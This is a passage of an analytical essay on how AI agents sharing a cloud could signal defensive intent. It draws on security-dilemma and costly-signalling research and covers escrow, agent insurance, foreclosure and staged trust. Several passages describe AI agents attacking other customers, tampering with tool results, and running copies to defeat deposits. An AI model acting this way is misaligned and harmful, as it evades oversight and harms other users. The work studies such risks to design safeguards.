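How much an agent holds relative to its need is probably the most useful clue. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more arms for. If A normally runs short by about 20 machines at the end of the month, a reserve of 25 is easy to explain. As an example with invented shares, if A has 300, and only one in twenty defensive agents would hold so many compared with six in ten expansionist agents, B's trust in A falls from 0.6 to about 0.11. Jervis would warn that a large reserve may belong to an unusually frightened agent, and that answering it with threats would make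 matters worse.

Network access is the nearest equivalent to mobility. A committee of experts at a disarmament conference between the wars classed arms that could not move themselves as useful only for defence. Russia partly limited its forces to defence by building railways with a wider gauge than its neighbours', which hindered both invaders and Russian armies going the other way. If the provider blocks outgoing connections from A's backup storage, A can use the storage to protect its files but not to break into other systems.

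A's tools can matter more than its machines. Software that repairs A's own programs is of little use against B. An exploit for a program that B uses and A does not is much harder to explain as defensive, and A might give up such exploits to signal its intentions. Most tools are less clear. For example, a model that builds exploits can be used to attack B, but it can also help A test its own defences.

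Whether A's purchase of spare machines looks defensive depends partly on how its location and timing relate to both agents' situations. Spare machines in a distant region protect A against a local outage, but buying them in B's region may also leave B short. A purchase just before the usual shortage fits A's explanation better than the same purchase on the day B has to renew its contracts.

The harm from a mistake depends partly on whether it can be reversed. If A takes some machines for a weekend, B can recover its position on Monday, but B can't safely wait to see whether A means well when A could delete B's only copy of a month's results.

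Five possible purchases by A show how these clues work together.

| A's purchase | What it mainly helps | How easily B could tell | Most useful clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service that finds and repairs flaws in A's own systems | Defence | Fairly easily | Tools and network access |
| Backup storage in another region, with no outgoing connections | Defence, though it softens retaliation | Easily, if the provider confirms the settings | Location and network access |
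| 25 general-purpose machines before the monthly shortage | Either | With difficulty | Amount and timing |
| A model that finds flaws and builds exploits | Either, with more danger to B | With difficulty | Tools and network access |
| First claim on every free machine in B's region | Attack by outbidding | Easily | Amount, location and timing |

Having first claim on every free machine is the clearest threat in the table, although it involves no hacking and A might call it insurance. It would give A far more than it needs in the one place where B cannot do without machines. A could get much the same protection by reserving 25 machines in another region.

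The exploit-building model is a harder case. A has a good defensive reason to want it, as the organisations in Project Glasswing did, and B cannot see which systems A uses it on. Restricting the model to a closed network containing only copies of A's own software would make its defensive use much easier to recognise. A could still save the exploits it found there and use them elsewhere.

The clues also go out of date quickly. A warship takes months to build, but A could open a blocked connection or load a new program in minutes. B would therefore need to keep checking, or have some assurance that A could not change the settings on its own.

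## Signals that an expansionist agent would not pay for

So far B has judged A by purchases that A made for its own reasons. A could also act specifically to show B its intentions. The simplest way would be to send a message explaining that the spare machines are for outages, but an expansionist A would send the same message. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) makes a similar point about AI companies. Their statements of ethical commitment are evidence of good intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave well. How much B can learn from a signal therefore depends partly on how hard it is to fake.

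### When a signal separates the types

A signal separates the types completely only if a defensive agent gains more from B's trust than it loses by sending the signal, and an expansionist agent gains less than it loses.

As a hypothetical example, suppose B will share its spare machines with A at the end of each month if it trusts A, and that this is worth 10 to A whether A is defensive or expansionist. If A can earn B's trust by giving 8 to charity, either type would donate and come out 2 ahead, so B learns nothing from the donation. If B insists on 12, neither type would donate. No donation size can distinguish the two types, because the donation costs both the same amount and earns both the same reward.

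Now suppose A asks the cloud provider to block all connections from its reserve to other customers' machines. A defensive A loses 2, because it recovers from outages a little more slowly. An expansionist A loses 15, because it had planned to use the reserve to break into other customers' systems. Sending the signal leaves the defensive A 8 better off and the expansionist A 5 worse off, so only the defensive A sends it. In practice, some defensive agents would not send the signal and some expansionist agents would. If nine in ten defensive agents send it and one in ten expansionist agents does, B's trust rises from 0.45 to 0.88.

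An expensive signal can even be evidence of expansionist intentions. An expansionist A may value B's trust more than a defensive A does, because it could attack once B had relaxed. If B's trust is worth 10 to a defensive A and 40 to an expansionist A, only an expansionist A would give 20 to charity to win it, so B should take the donation as a warning.

A signal that places little burden on the sender can still be informative if the sender commits in advance to a rule for when to send it. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, consider a state that may or may not be willing to fight for something it holds. Before the state knows whether it is willing, it commits by law or through an automated system to a rule about what it will do in each case. Because the state can't depart from the rule, the two actions only need to look different, and it can use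 the least burdensome ones available. If the state is likely to be willing to fight, the best rule is to do nothing when it is willing and take a burdensome action when it is not. Doing nothing then signals that the state is willing to fight.

That model is about resolve, but A's developer might use the same idea to show restraint. Before testing a new version of A, the developer could commit to having the provider display a public warning if that version fails. The warning could cost almost nothing, but the commitment would be hard to make binding, since a developer with a bad result would want to get out of it.

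### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists mostly work with two kinds of costly signal, which *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer later for breaking a commitment, for example by making a public threat that voters will remember. Leaders do better on average by tying hands, because a leader who keeps the commitment never suffers the penalty. But tying hands also makes war more likely, because it can lock a state into a fight it would otherwise have avoided. The danger of a promise of restraint is instead that it will lock the state into holding back.

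Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two kinds differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. Quek's examples concern states that threaten to fight, but the last column below applies the definitions to a promise by A to leave B alone.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word save the sender money? | Example for a state | Application to A |
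|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base abroad | A gives 50 machine-days to a public research pool |
| Instalment | Later | No | Maintaining the base | A signs a long contract to keep its reserve in a dearer, distant region |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it then pays nothing | Making a public threat | A's owner agrees to pay damages if A cancels B's jobs |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | A leaves a deposit with the provider, which returns it if A leaves B's jobs alone |

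Most real signals belong to several kinds at once. A's distant reserve, for instance, also makes it harder for A to crowd B out, which may reassure B more than the rent does.

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and bore a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

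| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only if it was reducible. For the other three kinds, a low cost did no better than none, and even a high instalment cost was not significantly better than none. The rows are hard to compare because, with no cost at all, the rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the wording. The participants were also people judging threats, whereas B would be software judging a promise of restraint. Still, credibility rose steadily with reducible costs, which is mildly encouraging for an agent that can afford only a small deposit.

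### Why an aggressor may pay and wait

The fullest study of how to signal restraint with advanced AI, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), is about the United States and its rivals. Patell and Guest start from the possibility that American AI could give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but a rival that expects one may fear for its survival and start a preventive war. The United States therefore has its own reasons to reassure its rivals.

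The model has three steps. First the United States, which is either restrained or aggressive, chooses a signal of size m. Next the rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by c. If it doesn't, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it is worth V_D to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and it lowers the rival's payoff by V_B, which is more than c. If the United States refrains, both sides get 0.

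Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, a war would cost the United States 20 (c), and an aggressive United States that avoided the war would later gain 100 (V_D). A restrained United States will pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one will pay up to 120 because it also expects the later gain. A sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore also deter the restrained type. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, because the United States must pay them whatever it does with its advantage. In the model, this happens whenever V_D is above zero, and a larger V_D widens the gap between what the two types will pay.

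Tied hands and reducible costs do better because the United States loses m only if it uses the advantage or, in the reducible case, if war breaks out. If m is at least as large as V_D, even an aggressive United States refrains from using the advantage, so the rival is safe. But the signal doesn't reveal which type the rival faces, because an aggressive United States prefers a peace worth 0 to a war worth −20 and therefore sends the same signal as a restrained one.

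Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive government may worry that its rivals will catch up if it leaves the advantage unused, a prospect that lowers its payoff by r. If r is at least c, and m is at least V_D + c, an aggressive United States would rather fight at once than send the signal. With the same numbers, this requires r of at least 20 and m of at least 120. Aggressive and defensive governments then act differently, but the rival learns that it faces an aggressor only by going to war with one. Sunk and instalment costs cannot separate the two types even in this way.

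These results assume that a signal of size m reduces both types' payoffs equally, so they don't rule out signals such as the blocked connections, which hurt an expansionist agent more than a defensive one. But they suggest that if B would otherwise strike, A will have trouble finding a signal that an expansionist agent would refuse to send. Even an expansionist agent might accept the block to avoid a fight. That would be good enough for B as long as the block stayed in place.

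Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure what will happen. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it. Suppose V_B is 200, so that the rival fights if it puts the chance of the worst outcome, in which all three are true, above 10%. If it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance is 15% and it fights. Lowering the last probability to 0.4 brings the chance down to 10%, which is enough to prevent the war. If the rival were certain of the first two, the last would have to fall to 0.1.

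Several modest measures might together produce a change of that size. Patell and Guest suggest sustained diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how AI models should behave. They think each would probably be too weak alone.

### When strength or aims change

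A *power shift* is a change in relative strength that makes an earlier promise less binding or an earlier cost trivial. If AI makes the American economy many times larger, a sum that looks enormous today may not matter then. Loss of reputation may matter less too, because a dominant country no longer depends on others' willingness to deal with it. Voters might not object to breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if their own country benefited. A fine of 500 might deter A while it has 20 machines but not once it has 2,000.

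A *type shift* is a change in an agent's aims after it has signalled them. Governments change leaders, and leaders change their minds. If a restrained United States becomes aggressive with probability p before it gains the advantage, the rival holds back only if

pV_B ≤ c, or p ≤ c/V_B.

If c is 20 and V_B is 200, the rival can tolerate a 10% chance of such a change. This formula assumes that nothing restrains the government after the change. A penalty of at least V_D would still restrain it, unless the change also increased what the government hoped to gain.

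Type shifts may be more common among software agents, because a developer can replace a model overnight. Suppose each retraining has a 2% chance of making a defensive A expansionist, and B can tolerate the same 10% risk. The chance that A has changed is 9.6% after five retrainings and 11.4% after six, so A would need to signal again before the sixth. B would find changes harder to track if A could alter its own model. Penalties that apply regardless of A's current aims should stay reliable for longer than evidence of its past aims.

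### How large a deposit would have to be

A deposit held by a third party, or *escrow*, is a reducible cost that can in principle be as large as necessary. If A attacks B, the third party keeps A's deposit.

Suppose an attack would gain A 100, and the holder detects attacks with probability 0.4. If A keeps its gain even when the holder detects the attack, attacking with a deposit of D at stake is worth

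100 − 0.4D,

which is negative only if D is more than 250. In general the deposit must exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. If detection also stops the attack, 150 is enough. But if A grows until an attack would gain it 1,000, and it would keep the gain, the deposit must exceed 2,500. The old deposit of 250 would then reduce the value of attacking only from 1,000 to 900.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) presents a working system of this kind that compensates users of AI agents. An agent's provider writes a promise as a rule that a program can check, such as "send email only to addresses on this list". The provider also locks money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed conditions. Separate software records the agent's actions and publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the record,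 so that later changes can be detected. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and puts up a small bond. An independent verifier checks the record, and the contract pays the user if the agent broke the rule. A provider that does not produce the record within three days loses the claim.

Across three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and other security details in a more structured form. The deposit needed to deter an attack worth 100 falls from 250 to about 157 at the lower detection rate and about 125 at the higher one.

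False alarms add a cost for honest agents. The false-positive rate was 6.7% with ordinary records and 7.4% with better ones. If somebody filed a claim every time and an honest A lost its whole deposit with each false positive, it would lose about 10 per run on average with ordinary records and 9 with better ones. For an attack worth 1,000, those losses would be ten times as large. A defensive agent with thin margins might reasonably refuse to post the deposit.

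Detection would probably be less reliable against an agent that was trying to hide something. Hua and colleagues assume that the agent cannot interfere with the recording software. They also cite an investigation by the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research into an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered their tools' results. The system also covers only promises that a program can check against a record, such as "never cancel a job that belongs to B", which excludes promises like "never prepare to attack B".

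Patell and Guest see three more difficulties with escrow between states:

- **When to return it.** If the holder returns the money on a fixed date, an aggressor can wait until the day after. They suggest a deposit that stays in place indefinitely while its owner goes on using it. The United States could, for example, keep AI chips in a country that could seize them, and use them remotely.
- **How much to ask for.** A sum large enough to deter an aggressor may be politically impossible, and a power shift may make it trivial later. The deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things that AI won't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.
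- **How to keep it safe.** A country strong enough to overrun its rivals may be able to take the deposit back by force. If the holder can destroy the deposit as soon as an attack begins, the aggressor has to strike two targets at once.

The first is easier for agents that run in the cloud. A already runs on machines that the provider can switch off, so the provider could hold A's access to them as a permanent deposit while A keeps working. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes "compute bonds", in which agents deposit processor hours or prepaid use of a model and forfeit them if they break a contract. The bond would at least be something A needs for its work, though it would lose value as computing became cheaper.

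### Taking the option away

Making an attack impossible is the alternative to making it expensive. According to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the idea of gaining credibility by tying one's own hands goes back to Schelling's work in the 1950s. Patell and Guest call a step that removes the option of attack altogether a "foreclosure guarantee". If rivals were sure that the United States had taken such a step, they wouldn't need to know its intentions.

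Developers could offer such a guarantee by building AI systems that cannot do certain dangerous things, or that always refuse to do them. They cannot do either with any confidence today. Users can often get models to do what their developers tried to prevent. A rival would also have to believe that no secret system existed, that ordinary research by AI would not produce new weapons, and that today's systems would not help build unrestricted successors.

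*Active shields*, an idea that Patell and Guest take from a 1987 book by Eric Drexler, are weapons that work only in response to an attack. They reassure others only if those others can confirm that the restriction is real, the owner has few unrestricted weapons, and neither side can fool the sensors. The owner might want to fake an attack to unlock the shield, and an enemy might want to hide a real attack. Limits on where a weapon works are simpler, because a missile can disable itself over a rival's territory based only on its location, without establishing who started the war.

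With *automatic degradation*, the owner's assets lock or destroy themselves if sensors detect that the owner has struck first. Patell and Guest compare this with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An enemy could trigger automatic degradation by faking evidence of a first strike.

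Each of these has a rough counterpart in a shared cloud:

- **Foreclosure.** The provider permanently removes A's permission to cancel jobs that belong to anyone else.
- **Active shield.** A's tool for locking out an account works only on accounts that the provider has confirmed are attacking A.
- **Automatic degradation.** A's passwords stop working if the provider's monitoring shows A deleting B's files.

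The first signal looks the most useful. It takes few resources, nobody has to judge who attacked whom, and A can't undo it because the provider controls the permission. It also stays in place if A is retrained. But it covers only one route of attack, and A's developer could open a second account under another name. B would find this as hard to rule out as a state would find a secret data centre.

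### Copies and owners

An agent has copies to fall back on, and it may also lose little by ruining its reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that reputation works only if agents have lasting identities, since otherwise a disgraced agent can return under a new identity.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent's choice between honesty and theft. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 of other people's money. It can earn a fee of 100 by being honest, or steal 500 and pay 50 to start again under a new name. Ignoring later income and the cost of tying up money, stealing pays unless the agent stands to lose a stake of more than 350. If a good reputation then doubles its business, the fee and the amount it can steal both double but the cost of a new name doesn't, so the necessary stake rises to 750. A better reputation gives an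 agent more to lose but also more to steal, and in the model the second effect can be larger. Requiring a stake also burdens honest agents, since they can't use the money they have staked.

An agent can also defeat a deposit by running copies of itself. Suppose A has left 250 with the provider, enough to make one attack worth 100 barely unprofitable. It then runs ten copies that attack ten customers at once, for a total gain of 1,000. Even if the provider is almost certain to catch at least one of them, A loses only 250. Either the deposit has to cover everything A and its copies could gain together, or each copy needs its own deposit.

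In most of these schemes, someone other than the agent provides the money. In Hua and colleagues' scheme, it is the agent's provider. If A cares only about deliveries, it may not care about its owner's losses. If A weighs those losses a quarter as much as its own gains, the deposit needed to deter an attack worth 100 rises from 250 to 1,000. A deposit can still help by giving the owner a reason to supervise A, but only if the owner can tell what A is about to do.

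Insurance weakens that reason. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard that combines escrow, collateral and optional cover from an underwriter. The underwriter and the pool of collateral bear the remaining risk. This protects customers, but an owner whose premium never changes has little reason to care whether A behaves. The owner would have more reason to care if the underwriter inspected A and raised the premium after each incident.

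### What restraint exposes

A signal of restraint can leave its sender open to attack. If A gives up its reserve and B turns out to be expansionist, A has made B's attack easier. If an enemy fools an active shield, A's defences can stay locked when A needs them. Rosenstock notes that expensive signals may also be incompatible with commercial success, in which case the well-behaved firms may be the ones that disappear.

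How much this matters depends on how far the signal changes what B does. In the game between A and B, suppose there is a 0.45 chance that B will hold back. A defensive A then does best to strike, which is worth about 0.48. If a signal raises the chance to 0.8 but costs A an extra e whenever B strikes anyway, sending it and holding back is worth

0.8 − 0.2e.

This is better than striking as long as e is below about 1.6, which is more than the whole value of peace. If the signal raises the chance only to 0.55, the limit on e falls to about 0.15. So A can accept much more exposure for a signal that B will believe than for one that B will probably ignore.

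A can also choose signals that leave it less exposed. Posting a deposit or giving up permission to cancel other customers' jobs leaves its backups and defences unchanged. A should insist on getting its deposit back if B attacks first. In Patell and Guest's model of reducible costs, the United States loses its deposit even when its rival attacks first. A should also prefer that forfeited money go to a third party rather than to B. In the system that Hua and colleagues built, the user who reports a violation receives the payment, even if that user tricked the agent into breaking its promise.

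Patell and Guest also warn that a signal may reveal something alarming. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming. Similarly, if A offered a deposit of 2,500, B might wonder what A could gain that required such a large deposit. A could start with a small deposit that covers one kind of harm and see how B responds before offering more.

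## Building trust in small steps

A and B could build trust the way lenders often do with borrowers they know little about, starting with a small loan and offering a larger one once it is repaid. The first step has to be small enough that a defensive agent will dare to take it, but large enough that an expansionist agent won't behave well just to get a chance at something bigger.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when a cooperative gesture of suitable intermediate size exists. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd, 2000) turned the common belief that trust grows from small cooperative gestures into a formal model that also covers groups of more than two. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd developed the argument further in a 2005 book.

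### How much to risk in the first round

In Kydd's model, two agents play the game twice, each choosing in each round whether to hold back or strike. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a version with the same payoffs as A and B have. The first round multiplies all of these payoffs by a number α, and the second uses them unchanged. If α is 0.5, the stakes in the first round are half those in the second. After the first round, each agent sees what the other did, revises its trust in the other and plays again.

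The most important outcome for reassurance is one where defensive agents hold back in round one and expansionist agents strike, so each agent learns the other's type. In round two, two defensive agents hold back again and get 1 each, while any other pair fights and gets 1/3 each. This outcome can last only if neither type would gain by acting like the other.

Suppose an expansionist A considers imitating a defensive agent. Holding back in round one costs it α/3 whatever B does, because it gets 2α/3 instead of α if B holds back, and 0 instead of α/3 if B strikes. The reward comes in round two, and only if B is defensive, which has probability t. B then holds back, so A gets 1 by striking instead of the 1/3 it would have got in a fight. A therefore declines to imitate if

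α/3 ≥ 2t/3, that is, if α ≥ 2t.

A defensive A gains α/3 in round one by holding back if B also holds back, and loses α/3 if B strikes. If B is defensive, A also gains 2/3 in round two, because the two of them avoid a fight. So a defensive A holds back if

tα/3 + 2t/3 ≥ (1 − t)α/3.

When t is at least 1/2, this is always true. When t is lower, it requires

α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Trust (t) | Smallest α that an expansionist agent will not imitate | Largest α that a defensive agent will risk |
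|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | No limit |

When trust is 1/3, the stakes in the first round can be anywhere from two-thirds to twice those in the second. With less trust, the first step has to be smaller. An expansionist agent is also less tempted to imitate a defensive one when trust is lower, because it is less likely to meet a defensive partner it can exploit later.

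B's trust in A was 0.45 after it noticed A's reserve. At that level, an expansionist A would imitate any first step less than nine-tenths the size of the main step. So even when two agents are only moderately suspicious of each other, the "small step" has to be almost as big as the main one.

If α is below the range and trust is below 1/2, expansionist agents imitate defensive ones some of the time, and defensive agents respond to restraint with restraint only some of the time. Suppose trust starts at 1/3. If every expansionist agent imitated, restraint in round one would leave trust at 1/3, which is too low for anyone to show restraint in round two. Trust must reach 1/2 after a restrained first round, so at most half of the expansionist agents can imitate.

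If trust starts above 1/2 and α is below 2t, both types hold back in round one, so neither agent learns the other's type. Defensive agents therefore still trust enough to hold back in round two, when expansionist agents exploit them. If α is above the range, both types strike in both rounds.

As in the one-round game, another possible outcome is that everyone strikes, whatever the stakes. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to do better. But two agents from different developers may have no shared habit of starting peacefully, so a published invitation to begin with a particular small exchange could help them even if it proves nothing about either agent's type.

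### Can anyone know another's intentions?

Kydd's result contradicts the offensive realists, a school of international relations theory that includes John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato. They hold that states can hardly ever be confident of one another's intentions and must therefore prepare for the worst. In a policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (Rosato, 2015), Rosato goes through the usual signs of peaceful intent and rejects each of them:

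- Great powers seldom make large cuts to their arms, because cuts would leave them vulnerable and make them look weak.
- They need a mixture of weapons for their various missions, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 states could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.
- Institutions such as the League of Nations did not allow penalties against members that broke the rules, so joining one proved little.
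- Past behaviour is a guide only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances.

Peaceful states also have a reason to hide their intentions, since looking aggressive may deter attackers. Rosato thinks future intentions are even harder to know because states can change type, for instance from peaceful to aggressive.

Offensive realists object specifically to signalling, raising what Yoder and Haynes call a "Goldilocks problem". A gesture big enough to convince anyone is too dangerous for a defensive state to make when states are frightened. When the danger is small, aggressive states make the gesture too, so it doesn't show which states are defensive.

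*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that the conditions usually thought best for reassurance do not solve this problem. If defence has the advantage and looks different from attack, every state buys defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery finds that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. The difficulty of standing out applies fairly directly to a well-run cloud. If every agent keeps backups and has tight permissions, A proves little by having them too, although B also needs less proof.

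Kydd answers that defensive and expansionist states lose equally if a partner exploits their restraint, but an expansionist state also gives up a chance to exploit the partner. A defensive state is therefore always somewhat more willing to hold back, and at some level of stakes it will do so when an expansionist state would not. In the 2005 book, Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The book's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose dramatic and often unilateral steps in the late 1980s eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist.

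The algebra supports Kydd, since 2t/(1 − 2t) is greater than 2t whenever trust is between 0 and 1/2. But to find this range, A and B would need a fair idea of each other's payoffs and of how much each trusts the other. At trust of 0.1, a first step of 0.2 is just large enough to stop imitation, and a step of 0.26 is too dangerous for a defensive agent. The offensive realists are wrong to say that no convincing signal can exist, but the margin for error may be too small to be useful. Kydd's two-round model also assumes that types stay the same, so it doesn't address Rosato's worry about future intentions.

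### What people did in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and told each player their own type and the chance that their partner was defensive, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The second round paid between nothing and $1, and α was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were correct, and stated how confident they were.

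The stakes affected behaviour in the direction Kydd predicted. Restraint became less common among both types as α rose, but it fell earlier and more steeply among expansionist players. Defensive players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at α = 0.2 and nearly 85% at α = 2. Since the three trust levels average one half, restraint at the lowest stakes was only slightly better evidence than no signal. Players seemed to understand this, because their trust rose more when a partner had held back at higher stakes. Pairs of defensive players were most likely to cooperate in round two after middling stakes, when signals were fairly common and fairly believable.

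However, they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that two defensive players will always cooperate in round two. With the three trust levels combined, the highest cooperation rate for any value of α was just over 40%. At the highest trust level, it was 54%. At the lowest, defensive pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80% of the time when stakes were moderate.

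Many defensive players seem to have been too pessimistic. They struck first 43.4% of the time even in conditions where holding back was the better choice. At high trust and α = 0.6, holding back in round one earned an average of $0.91 over the game, while striking earned $0.65. Yoder and Haynes found that players who mistakenly struck first guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who held back, and raised their trust less after seeing a partner hold back. Players did not improve with practice.

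If B expects some defensive agents to be pessimists, it should also start with a smaller step than Kydd's formula suggests. Suppose trust is 1/3 but four in ten defensive agents strike in round one regardless. The chance that the other agent holds back is then only 0.2, and substituting 0.2 for t in the two conditions gives a range from 0.4 to 2/3, instead of 2/3 to 2. This fits the early trials that Yoder and Haynes ran at low trust, where reassurance worked best at lower stakes than the theory predicted.

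Reassurance may also work least well on the people who need it most. *Price of Peace* describes two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A costly signal was most likely to change the minds of those who had needed reassurance least, so opinion became more polarised.

These participants were all human. An agent might calculate better than an undergraduate, or it might have learned the same pessimism from human writing. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) offers a little evidence that language models also become more careful as stakes rise. In its investment games, models were somewhat less willing to trust a partner when they had more to lose. If that holds for A and B, a small first step is more likely to be reciprocated.

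### Staged access for A and B

Suppose A and B each want to lend the other up to 100 idle machines at the end of the month. Holding back means returning the machines on time, and striking means keeping them. If the stakes are proportional to the number of machines and each agent's trust in the other is 0.45, they would learn almost nothing from a first exchange of 20 machines, because an expansionist agent would return 20 in order to keep 100 later. The first exchange would have to involve at least 90 machines.

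They could instead make the later stage smaller. If neither will risk more than 20 machines at first, they could agree to limit the second exchange to 22. That would make the first exchange a real test, but they would give up most of what they hoped to gain. If they added a third exchange of 100, the first would no longer be a real test, because an imitator considers everything it could gain later, not just in the next exchange.

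Limits on reserves could work the same way. Each agent would agree to keep no more than 50 spare machines in their shared region for a month, and then no more than 25. The cloud provider would publish the totals, because the model depends on each agent seeing accurately what the other did in round one. If B mistakes a billing error for a broken promise, both agents can end up worse off than before, even though A kept its promise.

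In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two language-model agents made concessions in stages while acting as rival producers, each choosing how much to sell. Both began at 5 units, the level at which neither could gain by changing alone. One then cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5. By the usual formula for this game, the first agent's profit fell from 25 to 24 and its rival's rose to 30. The rival then cut to 4 in response, and by the fifth round both had settled at 3.75 and earned about 28 each. This is an example of reciprocation more than reassurance, because neither agent had to work out whether the other was secretly expansionist. Mutual limits can also harm others, since producers who cut output together raise prices for everybody else. A cloud provider might object if A and B agreed to bid for fewer machines.

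Starting small also delays the benefits of full cooperation. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) studies this with a game in which a sender repeatedly decides how far to trust a receiver. In one version, the sender gets 24 by not trusting. Low trust gives the sender 32 if the receiver is honest and 20 if not, while high trust gives 56 or 0. Low trust therefore risks only 4 instead of 24, but in each round of low trust with an honest receiver, the sender gets 24 less than with high trust and the receiver gets 20 less.

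Kartal and colleagues compared games that offered several levels of trust with games that allowed only full trust or none. In theory, small steps help both sides if honest receivers are so rare that the sender would otherwise refuse to deal. If honest receivers are more common, the sender would deal without small steps, and offering them can reduce joint earnings. In the experiments, gradual trust raised joint earnings in only one of four comparisons, the one in which some computerised receivers always cheated and trusting paid relatively little. A and B should therefore go straight to the full arrangement if each already has good reason to trust the other, perhaps because the provider has backed up both agents' data.

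### Whether speed and repetition help

Software agents can deal with each other thousands of times a day, so it seems natural to replace one large test with many small ones. In Kydd's model, this can backfire. Suppose there are n equal tests before the main round, and that any strike leads to fighting from then on. If trust is below 1/2, an expansionist agent prefers to reveal itself at once only if

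α ≥ 2t/(1 − (n − 1)t),

where α is now the size of each test. At trust of 1/3, a single test must be at least 2/3 the size of the main round. With two tests, each must be at least as large as the main round, and with three, twice as large. With four or more, no size is large enough. An expansionist agent that strikes early has to fight through all the remaining tests for 1/3 each, while an imitator that meets a defensive partner gets 2/3 from each and can still strike at the end. More tests therefore make it more attractive to keep up the pretence.

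Repeated interaction is better at making agents behave well than at revealing what they want. Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* extends the argument to non-altruistic actors who deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the stakes are the same in every round, there is no fixed last round, and a defensive B would never cooperate again after a strike. An expansionist A that strikes gains 1/3 once and loses 1/3 in every later round. If A values each round δ times as much as the one before, it holds back whenever δ is at least 1/2, so B would be safe without learning A's type.

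Shorter gaps between rounds raise δ. If A values next month half as much as this month, δ is 0.5 for monthly dealings and about 0.98 for daily ones. But more frequent dealings also let A cheat many times before B notices. If B takes a month to discover the cheating, A gets a month of gains, and dealing every minute protects B no better than dealing monthly. B would benefit more from faster monitoring than from more frequent exchanges. As with Fearon's gunslingers, none of this works if A's strike would permanently disable B.

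A known end date also weakens the incentive. If both agents know their arrangement ends on 30 June, an expansionist A will strike that day. A suspicious B will want to pull out on the 29th, which gives A a reason to strike on the 28th, and so on. If there is some chance that a partner is committed to returning cooperation, this unraveling can be delayed until near the end. But Kartal and colleagues point out that when a relationship has a fixed end, the sender has less and less reason to raise the stakes, because there is less time left to benefit. In an earlier experiment with a fixed number of periods, successful employers and workers started with high wages and high effort rather than building up gradually. A and B could avoid a known last day by letting their arrangement renew automatically, with a small random chance of ending each week.

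### Growing stronger and waiting

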